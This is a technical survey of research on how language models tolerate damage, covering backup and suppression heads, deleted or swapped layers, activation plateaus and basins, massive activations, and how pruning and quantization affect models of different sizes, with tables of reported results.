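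- **Overconfidence.** Raising a token's probability from 95% to 99% reduces the training loss by only 0.04 nats if the token is right. If it is wrong and the remaining probability was all on the correct token, the loss rises by 1.6 nats. Removing head 10.7's direct effect changed GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident, which fits this explanation but could be incidental.
- **Crude copying.** A word that has appeared once in a text is more likely to appear again. Early heads may learn to copy such words too readily, and later heads may learn to correct them.
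- **Shared embeddings.** GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to produce logits, which pushes it toward repeating the current token. Suppressing heads could counter this. But Pythia models have separate matrices and still show weaker copy suppression, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The iterative inference hypothesis can account for counterweights as well as backups, because a layer that corrects the remaining error in a prediction adds less when earlier layers have supplied more. Suppose the right level for a logit is 3 and a later part closes half of any gap. If the earlier parts supply x, the later part adds

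0.5 × (3 − x) = 1.5 − 0.5x

Suppose an earlier part of the model contributes x logits and a later part adds 1.5 − 0.5x, so the later part adds more when the earlier part contributes less. When x is 2, the later part adds 0.5. If an ablation reduces x to 0, the later part adds 1.5, which restores 1 of the 2 lost logits. The model doesn't need to detect the damage or to have been trained with parts missing for this to happen.

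Some heads respond to their own output in the same graded way. When Rushing and Nanda added the output of a head in GPT-2 medium to its own input at 1, 3 or 5 times its normal strength, larger additions reduced the head's contribution further. But other heads contributed more when given their own output, and the 16 relays also reinforce a signal instead of correcting it, so the hypothesis can describe only part of what these models do.

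### What would decide between the explanations

The clearest evidence for switching would be a component whose output stays constant while the experimenter varies another component's signal across its natural range, and which becomes active only when the experimenter ablates that other component. The two IOI heads that hardly responded to the doses, 10.1 and 10.6, are worth checking because Wang and colleagues had classified them as backups. They may instead make a small, steady contribution. Running the knockout and the series of doses on the same sentences, and plotting each sentence separately, would show whether either head has a threshold.

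The same test would be more informative on components chosen for how they respond to a removal. Gong and colleagues' method ranks components by how much their importance grows after a removal, regardless of which tokens they favor. Applying doses to the highest-ranked components would show whether the straight line also fits the strongest candidates for switching.

McDougall and colleagues propose checking whether suppressing heads appear at the same time as the copying heads they oppose, which could be done with saved copies of a model from different stages of training. If they do, that would support the idea that the balance forms during ordinary training.

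## Why do small disturbances and missing layers often leave the prediction unchanged?

A language model can keep its prediction after losing a part even when no other component takes over that part's work. Each layer of a transformer only adds to the residual stream, so removing one leaves most of the signal intact. Trained models also respond very little to changes in the stream below a certain size. Neither kind of tolerance covers the whole model, and in some models losing a few neurons or activation values destroys the output.

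### Getting past a missing layer

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write a layer's effect on the residual stream as

new h = h + F(h)

A layer receives the stream h and adds F(h) to it. Deleting the layer removes F(h), and the next layer receives h unchanged. The path that carries h past the layer is called a residual connection. Without residual connections, each layer would replace its input instead of adding to it, so deleting a layer would give the next one a kind of input it never received in training.

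Each layer also improves the prediction only a little. Belrose and colleagues compared each layer's update in Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, with the direction that would most reduce the model's prediction error. At every layer, at least 95% of the updates pointed at least slightly in that direction. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, never exceeded 0.05, but this is still far above chance. These results fit the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that each layer slightly refines the prediction. When they deleted the layers one at a time, deleting the first did serious harm, but deleting any other barely raised perplexity.

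*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) extended the test to four GPT-2 and four Pythia models on a million tokens of text. The researchers deleted single layers and swapped neighboring ones. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining, and those with more layers tolerated the changes better. The researchers could not separate the effect of having more layers from two other differences: OpenAI trained the GPT-2 models with dropout, and GPT-2 layers have fewer parameters than Pythia's, so deleting one removes less.

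The first layer was again the exception. Without it, the models spread their probability over many tokens. Lad and colleagues suggest that this layer works as an extension of the embedding, the step that turns each token into a vector. The residual connection still carries the stream past a missing first layer, but the later layers can't use it. A residual connection therefore makes a model tolerant of a missing layer only if the remaining layers can work with the unchanged stream.

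Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, and the equation suggests why. If layer f normally comes before layer g, the stream after both is

h + f(h) + g(h + f(h))

Swapping layers f and g gives h + g(h) + f(h + g(h)). If neither layer's update depends much on the other's, the original and swapped orders both give a result close to h + f(h) + g(h). Deleting f removes its whole contribution, leaving only h + g(h). The last two layers of the Pythia models were not independent in this way, and swapping them ruined the predictions.

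### Deleting layers from newer models

*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) deleted layers from two more recent models and measured perplexity on about 5,000 words of Wikipedia text. Perplexity varied widely depending on which layer was deleted. Layer numbers start at 0.

| Model | Layers removed | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (36 layers) | 17 | 2.5% |
| | 6 | 73.9% |
| | 15, 17 and 20 | 10.2% |
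| | 1 and 2 | 422.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | 11 or 25 | 9.2% |
| | 2 | 24.1% |
| | 10, 11 and 25 | 28.3% |
| | 2, 3 and 5 | 489.5% |

These percentages can't be compared with the 72 to 95% from the older models, because perplexity doesn't measure how many predictions stay the same. A 2.5% rise in perplexity means that the average loss per token grows by about 0.025 nats, and a 73.9% rise means that it grows by about 0.55 nats. Garcia deleted only a few of the layers one at a time, so the full range may be wider. Still, the results contradict any general claim that a model can do without any one layer after the first.

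Deleting several layers together usually does more damage than the total from deleting each one separately. In GPT-2 Medium, removing layers 5, 13 and 15 one at a time raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%, a total of 17.0%. Removing all three together raised it by 22.3%. Garcia attributes the difference to each removal slightly changing what the later layers receive, which makes the next removal more damaging.

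But removing more layers sometimes does less harm. In Qwen3-8B, removing layer 3 along with layers 1 and 2 reduced the rise from 423% to 112%. Presumably layer 3 did something damaging with the abnormal stream it received.

Garcia's layer swaps agree with the older finding that changing the order of layers does less harm than removing them. Exchanging layers 25 and 26 of Llama-3.1-8B changed the output distribution by an average of only 0.001 nats of KL divergence, while removing layer 25 raised perplexity by 9.2%. A harmless swap is not evidence that one of the layers is redundant, because two useful layers can work equally well in either order.

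### Plateaus and boundaries

A model can also tolerate changes to the stream itself. *Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) describes experiments that gradually turn the activations for one text into those for another. Activations in the later layers may hardly change for most of the way, except for a rapid shift somewhere in the middle. The stretches where they hardly change are called activation plateaus.

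Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, measured this with pairs of prompts. They took the residual stream after the first layer, at the last token, and replaced it with a blend of the two prompts' values:

A + α × (B − A)

At α = 0 the model receives its normal activation for the first prompt, and at α = 1 it receives the one for the second. The experimenters tried 50 values of α and measured how far the final layer's activation moved, as a fraction of the distance between its values at α = 0 and α = 1. If the model responded in proportion, a quarter of the change at the input would produce a quarter of the change at the output.

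One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" instead of "very". The most likely next words are "quiet" and "a", respectively. In Qwen2-0.5B, the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. The logit difference between the two predictions followed a similar curve. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the prompts lie in separate stable regions, within which small changes have little effect on the output.

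For prompts with similar meanings, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust" rising from an old book, the curve was close to a straight line. The experimenters take this to mean that both prompts lie in the same region, with no boundary between them. The difference between similar and dissimilar pairs was smaller in larger Qwen2 models. They suggest this is because more capable models make finer distinctions.

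They then ran 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts through OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion. The jumps were steeper in larger models of both families, and they became steeper during training. Models with random weights gave nearly straight lines. Plateaus are therefore learned, unlike residual connections, which are part of the architecture. A disturbance that reaches the boundary changes the output more abruptly when the jump is steeper, so steeper jumps alone do not make a larger model safer to damage.

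Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma. Later experiments that used rotations instead of blends found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, so the exception may depend on the method or the model version.

### Do later layers correct errors?

A plateau could form because later layers ignore a small disturbance, or because they move the stream back toward a normal state. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) present evidence for the second explanation in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They created artificial activations with the same averages and correlations as real ones and inserted them into the middle of each model. Real activations usually grow longer from layer to layer. The artificial ones instead shrank at many layers, but began to grow at nearly the normal rate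 after passing through more layers. This evidence is indirect, since activations can grow at the same rate without being in the same state.

The same study found that pairs of real activations lie in separate "basins". Within a basin, the layers pull nearby points closer together relative to their surroundings, and between two basins they spread points apart. Artificial activations generally shared a single basin. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found that artificial activations lacked the plateaus that surround real ones. A model seems to be protected mainly in the states that real text produces, so damage that has already pushed it far from those states may leave it less able to tolerate further damage.

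Finlayson and colleagues also tested whether basins affect a model's output. They pushed activations for English text toward Chinese, adjusting the strength of the push for each token so that the activation landed inside the neighboring basin. On text unlike the tuning data, the model's top choice was a non-Chinese token 6.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the best push of fixed strength. The improvement is modest, but it supports the idea that crossing into another basin changes the output.

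### Some directions matter more than others

The effect of a disturbance depends on its direction as well as its size. A feature is a concept that corresponds to a direction in the model's residual stream, and many researchers think a language model represents more features than the stream has dimensions. If so, the feature directions can't all be at right angles, so each active feature adds a little noise to others. In theory, a model that computes with such features has to suppress this noise without suppressing the features, so it should be more sensitive to disturbances along feature directions than along mixtures of them.

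Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this mainly in Gemma-2-9B. They rotated an activation a at layer 2 toward a chosen direction without changing its length:

rotated a = cos(α) × a + sin(α) × |a| × d

Here α is the angle, |a| is the length of the activation, and d is a direction of length 1 at right angles to it. The activation's length never changes, so differences in length can't explain why one direction has more effect than another. The experimenters measured how far the stream moved at the second-to-last layer and took the median over 30 short prompts. They treated the angle at which this movement passed a threshold as the point where the activation leaves the plateau.

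They then rotated activations toward mixtures of two directions. Let x and y be the parts of the change along each direction when a mixture leaves the plateau, and let X and Y be the changes needed along each direction alone. The results closely followed the curve

(x/X)^p + (y/Y)^p = 1

If p is 2, a mixture of directions leaves the plateau at the same size of change as a single direction, once each direction is scaled by its own sensitivity. If p is larger than 2, the mixture has to be larger to leave it. For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the required change is 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as for either one alone.

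| Directions in the pair | Mean p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: average difference between prompts that differ in one concept, such as "he" and "she" | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| Most active sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| MELBO: directions that a search found to have large downstream effects | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Average difference between randomly paired activations | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
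| Principal components: directions in which activations vary most | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

The random pairings are the strictest control. The experimenters built them from real activations in the same way as the contrastive directions, but without a shared concept. When they gradually turned contrastive directions toward random ones, p fell from about 2.4 to 2.0. The mean p for contrastive directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across six models and many changes to the set-up.

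The effect is consistent but small. With p at 2.42, an even mixture has to go only about 6% further than a pure direction. The true effect may be larger, because the tested directions only approximate whatever features the model uses. In a toy network whose features the experimenters knew, p fell from 3–3.4 to 2.3–2.6 when the directions were moderately misaligned. But the toy network has only two layers and differs from a language model in other ways.

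Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also acknowledge other explanations for the plateaus. Training might produce a general robustness unrelated to features, or later layers might return the stream to a lower-dimensional surface where normal activations lie. In preliminary searches, they also found directions with a high p that did not otherwise behave like features, so a high p alone does not identify a feature.

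Random noise is also unlikely to point in any one important direction. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and a given one is typically about 1/64, so nearly all of the disturbance lies in other directions. A deliberate change can lie entirely along the important direction. Finlayson and colleagues moved one activation in Llama 3 8B Instruct, at the first token of its response, into the basin associated with refusals, and the model then refused to explain why the sky is blue.

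### A few very large activations

Most models also have a few values in the residual stream, usually fewer than ten, that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. These massive activations appear in early layers, stay roughly constant through the middle of the network and fade near the end. They often occur at the first token, whatever the text is about.

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, set the largest activation values to zero in three small models. In a GPT model trained on Shakespeare, zeroing four of them cut accuracy from 63.5% to 26.0%, while zeroing four random values left it at 63.7%. In Pythia-160M, zeroing the six largest cut accuracy from 41.2% to 21.1%, while zeroing six random values lowered it only to 40.6%.

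The replacement value matters here too. Fahradyan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sun and co-authors in which zeroing massive activations severely damaged the model, but replacing them with their averages did almost no harm. Later layers evidently rely on these values as constants, which carry little information about the particular text.

Very large activation values may also help produce the tolerance described above. A neuron responds differently once its weighted input crosses a boundary, and Fahradyan and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, one very large value keeps the activation far from all such boundaries. Small disturbances are then less likely to cross one. The researchers tested this by making small changes to the input that were chosen to alter the prediction. In the Shakespeare model, 59.4% of predictions stayed the same, but only 2.0% did when the four largest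 values were set to zero. In Pythia-160M, only 6.6% stayed the same with the model intact, so a model can tolerate random damage and still have little resistance to a well-chosen change.

Massive activations do not seem to be just a side effect of the architecture. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes an attempt to make them unnecessary by giving models with 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their answers. The models still formed the same kind of outlier inside the new channel.

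Single weights can be just as important. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that zeroing OLMo-7B's "super weights", a few weights that earlier work had identified as critical, multiplied the model's perplexity by 4,400. Looking for the largest weights doesn't reliably find the critical ones, because very large weights in some other models turned out not to be critical.

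### Four neurons or more than a thousand

In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) looked for critical neurons in two models that answer questions about images, LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B. They ranked the neurons by estimated importance and masked them, starting with the most important, until the model stopped producing meaningful text.

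LLaVA collapsed after the experimenters masked five inner neurons in its MLP layers, or four of those layers' outputs. Masking the same neurons caused the collapse for all ten kinds of object in the images, and all of these neurons were in layers 1 and 30 of the 32-layer language model. The experimenters had to mask 1,200 to 10,600 inner neurons, or 1,000 to 14,400 outputs, before InstructBLIP collapsed, depending on the object. Once a model had collapsed, it also failed on prompts without images.

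As the experimenters masked the first four inner neurons in LLaVA, its descriptions of cars matched the pictures less and less well, but perplexity stayed at about 2. Masking the fifth raised perplexity to more than 8,000, so anyone watching perplexity alone would have had almost no warning of the collapse.

The gap between the two models is weaker evidence than it seems, because Lu and colleagues ranked the neurons differently in each. For LLaVA, they ranked neurons only by how strongly they activated, which would put any massive activations at the top. For InstructBLIP, they also considered how sensitive the model's loss was to each neuron. This second ranking may have placed the most damaging neurons lower, so a handful of differently chosen neurons might be enough to make InstructBLIP collapse too. Lu and colleagues note that their method finds a set of neurons large enough to cause collapse,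 but that a smaller set might exist.

In both models, masking the same number of randomly chosen non-critical neurons had a negligible effect. This is very weak evidence that a model would survive targeted damage. LLaVA's language model has 352,256 inner MLP neurons (32 layers of 11,008), so a random sample of five would include any of the five critical neurons only about once in 14,000 tries.

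## Do larger models absorb more damage than smaller ones?

Many people expect larger models to tolerate damage better because they have more parts to spare. That expectation combines three questions, which can have different answers:

- **Score lost:** When engineers remove the same share of the weights from a small model and a large one, or store both with the same number of bits, which loses more of its score?
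- **Loss restored:** When the same amount of useful signal disappears inside each model, how much of it do the remaining parts restore?
- **Parts that respond:** How many other components change what they contribute?

A large model could lose less of its score than a small one because pruning did less damage inside it, even if its other parts restored little. Many components could also respond to the damage without restoring much, if their changes canceled out.

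### Removing the same share of the weights

Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), in *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, provide some of the best evidence for the common belief. They pruned ten models with 1.3 to 30 billion parameters, removing between 10% and 90% of each. They used three methods (deleting individual weights, merging layers and narrowing layers) and tested the results on eight tasks. They then fitted a formula to the scores:

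score after pruning = original score × P₀ × (1 − r)^α

Here r is the fraction removed, and α sets how steeply the score falls as r grows. P₀ is an offset that lets the curve start above or below the original score. For OPT-30B, P₀ is 0.99 and α is 0.53, so with 30% removed the formula gives 0.99 × 0.7^0.53, or 82% of the original score.

Sengupta and colleagues report that LLaMA-13B and OPT-30B stayed competitive until 30–40% was removed, while LLaMA-3.2-3B dropped sharply before 20% and Phi-3-mini, another small recent model, also declined quickly. They attribute the difference to redundancy in larger models, but their fitted coefficients show a less consistent pattern. The last two columns below are calculated from the formula.

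| Model | Original average score | P₀ | α | Score kept, 30% removed | Score kept, 80% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 64% | 46% |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 75% | 51% |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 69% | 55% |
| OPT-13B | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 75% | 47% |
| OPT-30B | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 82% | 42% |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 73% | 43% |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 64% | 48% |
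| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 45% | 36% |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 55% | 34% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 71% | 46% |

With 30% removed, the larger OPT models generally keep more of their score, which supports the belief that larger models absorb more damage. But LLaMA-13B keeps less than LLaMA-7B, and LLaMA-3.2-3B keeps far less than the slightly smaller OPT-2.7B. Comparing a small recent model with a large older one therefore mixes the effect of size with the effects of model family and training.

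With 80% removed, OPT-30B keeps the smallest share of its original score of any OPT model. Most models score close to chance by then, so a model that started higher loses a larger share of its score. This may be why Sengupta and colleagues describe larger models as more tolerant in their results but conclude that sensitivity to pruning increases with scale. In the OPT family, α tends to rise with size, but it is a poor guide to how mild pruning affects a model because it describes the whole curve, including the part where scores are near chance.

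The formula is also approximate. Its average error on new pruning levels reached 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it doesn't capture the flat stretch that some models show at first.

The task often matters more than the model's size. With half of the model removed, the formula for reasoning tasks (α = 0.22) gives 82% of the original score, while the formula for questions about a passage (α = 2.42) gives 27%. Guessing probably accounts for part of this gap, because the reasoning tasks are multiple-choice and the passage questions require free-form answers.

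### Models of similar size can differ a hundredfold

In *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided the guessing floor by measuring loss instead of accuracy. They gave each model a problem with a correct solution and computed the average negative log-probability of the solution's tokens before and after pruning. Their main pruning method deletes the weights closest to zero, using one threshold for the whole model. The table gives the rise in loss on mathematics, in nats per token.

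| Family | Parameters | 30% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 270M | 3.49 | 11.21 |
| | 1B | 1.31 | 13.78 |
| | 4B | 0.83 | 7.00 |
| | 12B | 0.68 | 17.10 |
| | 27B | 4.04 | 15.21 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B | 0.49 | 4.72 |
| | 1.7B | 0.24 | 3.60 |
| | 4B | 0.00 | 1.31 |
| | 8B | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| | 14B | 0.06 | 0.67 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that tolerance peaks at a middle size in both families, 12B in Gemma-3 and 14B in Qwen3. The evidence for Gemma-3 is clear with 30% removed, where the 27B model does worse than even the 270M one. With 50% removed, all five Gemma-3 models have collapsed, and the 4B model does least badly. The evidence for Qwen3 is weaker. The 14B peak comes from earlier measurements, and 14B is the largest Qwen3 model in this table, so the table can't show a decline beyond it. With 50% removed, tolerance in Qwen3 rises with each increase in size.

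Differences between families are much larger. With 30% removed from four models near 30B parameters, mathematics loss rose by 0.02 nats for OLMo-3-32B, 0.17 for Muse-30B, 0.68 for Gemma-4-31B and 4.04 for Gemma-3-27B. A rise of 4.04 nats means the probability of each correct token fell by a factor of about 57 on a geometric average. Cheng and colleagues did not determine which design or training features cause these differences.

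The pruning method also matters a great deal. Removing half the weights of Gemma-3-4B raised its mathematics loss by 7.00 nats with the cruder method, but by only 0.48 with Wanda, which also considers how active each weight's input is. Wanda leaves the embeddings intact, which may explain part of the difference. Cheng and colleagues did not try Wanda on the 27B model, so that model's collapse may reflect the crude pruning more than the model's size.

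They also fitted what they call a scaling-down law. For mathematics and code, it predicts

rise in loss = A × (fraction removed / 0.3)^γ

The amplitude A depends on the model's size, its original loss and the amount of training data. For mathematics, γ is 3.75, so removing 30% instead of 20% makes the predicted rise about 4.6 times as large. The law made fairly good predictions for new training stages of Pythia models within the range of sizes used to fit it, 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Its coefficients had to be refitted for another model family.

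Predictions for larger models were worse. In one test, a regression fitted to smaller models was used to predict the response of Pythia-6.9B, which is about five times larger than any model in the fit. The regression used size, original loss and training data, and was off by 0.23 nats on mathematics. The smaller models' median response curve, which ignored all three, was off by 0.05 nats.

### Following an equal loss through six models

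Neither pruning study shows whether a model keeps its score because pruning did little internal damage or because other parts compensated for the damage. Gupta and colleagues distinguished between these explanations in six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. On the IOI task, they damaged the heads that retrieve the correct name and measured the correct name's lead over the other name.

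As in their GPT-2 XL experiment, the harm H, which is the drop in the lead, is what remains of the damaged heads' lost contribution after the rest of the model has responded:

H = D − R − B − N

D, the deficit, is the direct contribution that the damaged heads lose. R, the release, is the gain from weaker copy suppression. B, the backup response, is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and N is the effect of the final normalization. A negative R, B or N adds to the harm.

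The ten most important retrieval heads contributed between 1.3 and 3.7 logits, depending on the model, so ablating the same number of heads in each model would have damaged them unequally. Gupta and colleagues therefore compared the models at a deficit of 0.5 logits, interpolating between ablations of different strengths. In Pythia-410M, the other parts restored about 0.55 logits, leaving the lead slightly larger than before the damage. In Pythia-12B, the output still lost about 0.38 logits.

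They then calibrated the ablations to a deficit of about 0.8 logits and tested them on 2,000 new sentences. All values except those in the last column are in logits.

| Model | D | R | B, attention | B, MLP | N | H | Share of D restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.171 | −0.010 | 0.120 | −0.067 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.106 | −0.085 | 0.045 | −0.226 | 128% |
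| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.754 | −0.002 | 0.028 | −0.027 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.476 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.009 | 0.561 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0.581 | 32% |

For Pythia-12B, the formula gives 0.851 − 0.076 − (0.071 + 0.073) − 0.049, or about 0.58 logits of harm. For Pythia-410M, it gives 0.797 − 0.583 − (0.171 − 0.010) − 0.120, or −0.067 logits, which means the lead grew slightly.

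Recovery appears to fall in a step rather than gradually as model size increases. The three smaller models recovered the whole deficit or more, while the three larger ones recovered between a third and a half. The two largest recovered the same share, although one has almost twice as many parameters.

### Why the larger models recover less

Part of the explanation is that Pythia-12B has less suppression to release when damaged. In the intact 410M model, the copy-suppression heads take about 1.1 logits off the correct name's lead, or 25% of it. In the 12B model, they take off 0.2 logits, or 5%. The small model's apparent spare capacity is therefore largely a balance between opposing parts that already existed before the damage.

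Gupta and colleagues hypothesize that smaller models have more suppression because they overshoot and need later heads to correct the excess, while larger models form the answer more precisely. They applied the final normalization and output matrix after each layer to see how the lead develops. In the four smaller models, the average lead rose above its final value and then fell, whereas in the two largest it peaked at the output.

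The evidence for this hypothesis is limited. Overshoot and suppression broadly developed together during the training of four models, but this is only a correlation. The overshoot also disappears from the averages when the comparison is with all other tokens instead of the other name.

Suppression also can't explain why the 1B and 1.4B models recovered so well. The table shows almost no release of suppression in either, yet both recovered the full deficit because other attention heads contributed more. The extra contribution was 1.11 logits in the 1B model and 0.75 in the 1.4B model, but less than 0.1 in each of the three larger models. This difference accounts for most of the drop in recovery between 1.4B and 2.8B.

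### More heads respond, with less net effect

The larger models did not simply lack backup heads. Gupta and colleagues counted the fewest heads that together supplied 90% of the positive attention response, and found nine in the 410M model, one in the 1B model and 34 in the 12B model. Pythia-12B has 1,440 heads in total and Pythia-410M has 384, so the responding heads made up about 2% of the total in both.

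To test whether these heads protect the answer, the experimenters damaged the retrieval heads again but held the responding heads at their outputs from the intact model. In another condition, they also held the two copy-suppression heads fixed. The last four columns are in logits.

| Model | Responding heads | Harm with normal responses | Harm with backups held fixed | Harm with backups and suppression held fixed | Deficit |
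|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 9 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 1B | 1 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 1.4B | 14 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| 2.8B | 19 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 | 0.89 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 12B | 34 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.85 |

Blocking the backups increased the harm in every model. In the 12B model, it added 0.30 logits, although the net attention response was only 0.07. This may be because some heads respond helpfully and others harmfully, so that the changes nearly cancel, but Gupta and colleagues have not tested this. The two figures also measure different things, because blocking a head removes its direct contribution and also affects later components.

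In the three largest models, blocking both kinds of response made the harm larger than the original deficit, so the remaining changes in those models must have been harmful on balance.

In the 1B model, one kind of repair can replace another. Blocking its single backup head had little effect, but when the suppression heads were blocked too, the entire deficit appeared in the output. Presumably, when the backup head could no longer raise the correct name's score, the suppression heads lowered that score less. Blocking only one route at a time would not have revealed how much the model depended on the two together.

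### How far the result reaches

Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern when they damaged the retrieval heads by rounding the heads' weights to 4 bits. The share of the deficit that reached the output rose from 0.55 in Pythia-410M to 0.91 in Pythia-12B, though not steadily. In OPT, an older family from Meta, it rose from 0.41 at 125 million parameters to 0.98 at 6.7 billion. They chose the rounding steps to minimize error in the weights, unlike in their deliberately crude test on Pythia-410M. They still rounded only the retrieval heads, whereas ordinary quantization also affects the parts that might compensate for the damage.

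The experimenters pruned half of the eligible heads in each model. When they chose sets that happened to include many important retrieval heads, the other parts restored less of the loss in larger models than in smaller ones. With ordinary random sets, the average repair was close to zero at every size and showed no consistent trend.

There are several reasons not to treat this as a general law of size:

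- **One task.** All the sentences came from 30 IOI templates, and other abilities may depend on different kinds of repair.
- **One training run per size.** The confidence intervals cover variation between sentences. They don't show whether a second 12B model, trained from another random start, would behave the same way.
- **Unequal training per parameter.** Every Pythia model saw about 300 billion tokens. That is roughly 730 tokens per parameter for the 410M model but only 25 for the 12B model, so the larger models are also less thoroughly trained for their size.
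- **Two suppression heads at every size.** A larger model may have more than two, in which case the analysis counts the others as part of the backup response. This could distort the split between R and B, but not the total repair, which depends only on D and H.

The harm was also too small to change many answers. Pythia-12B normally puts the correct name 4.32 logits ahead, so losing 0.58 still leaves it 3.74 ahead. The experiment shows that more of the damage reaches the output in the larger Pythia models, but it doesn't show that these models fail more often.

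### Quantization at different sizes

Cheng and colleagues also rounded the weights of 14 models. With 6 or 8 bits, the loss stayed within 0.01 nats of the original in every model. With 4 bits, larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same family:

| Family | Rise in mathematics loss at 4 bits, in nats | Rise at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 (270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B) | 1.99, 0.95, 0.72, 0.40, 0.33 | 26.2, 15.3, 21.7, 20.2, 18.5 |
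| Qwen3 (0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B) | 0.56, 0.40, 0.13, 0.28, 0.09 | 8.8, 9.5, 10.7, 12.9, 9.3 |
| OLMo-3 (7B, 32B) | 0.16, 0.04 | 4.7, 0.7 |

Gemma-3-27B tolerated 4-bit rounding better than any smaller Gemma-3 model, even though it collapsed when pruning removed 30% of its weights. So a model's tolerance depends on the type of damage. At 3 bits, larger models were not consistently more tolerant in either Gemma-3 or Qwen3. The rounding method was simple, though, with one scale for each output channel, and better methods can keep 3-bit models usable.

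Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models*, used one such method, GPTQ, which adjusts the rounding to limit errors in each layer's output. They quantized Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and fitted

−ln(accuracy) = constant × N^−0.359 × (log₂ B)^−1.067 × (log₂ C)^−0.032 × G^0.073

N is the number of parameters, B the number of bits, C the number of text samples used to tune the rounding, and G the number of weights that share a scale. Accuracy here is corrected for guessing. The formula also predicted results for Qwen3-32B, which Zhou and colleagues had left out of the fit.

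The exponent on N describes the accuracy of a quantized model, not the accuracy it lost to quantization. Because the formula multiplies separate terms for size and bits, going from 4 bits to 3 raises −ln(accuracy) by 28% at any size. Doubling the number of parameters lowers it by 22%, which almost exactly offsets the increase.

Even so, the larger model can lose fewer points. Suppose a small model has an accuracy of 0.45 at 4 bits and a large one has 0.82. Raising −ln(accuracy) by 28% lowers the small model's accuracy by about 9 points, to 0.36, and the large one's by about 4, to about 0.78, although the formula treats them as equally sensitive. A smaller drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a larger model has absorbed more internal damage.

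At 2 bits, the formula no longer holds and size matters more clearly. All models below 2 billion parameters collapsed. Those with at least 4 billion could still recall and apply knowledge if tuning used enough samples and few weights shared a scale, but they failed at reasoning. Reasoning was also the ability most sensitive to the number of bits in the main experiments. This is consistent with the pruning results of Sengupta and colleagues, because most of the tasks they call reasoning, such as choosing a plausible ending to a story, are ones Zhou and colleagues class as applying knowledge.

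*A Generalized Spectral Framework to Expain Neural Scaling and Compression Dynamics* (Zhang, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect such differences between tasks. In its simplified model of learning, tasks on which the loss falls more slowly during training are also less robust to compression. The paper does not test the theory experimentally, and the theory concerns training time and task difficulty more than model size.

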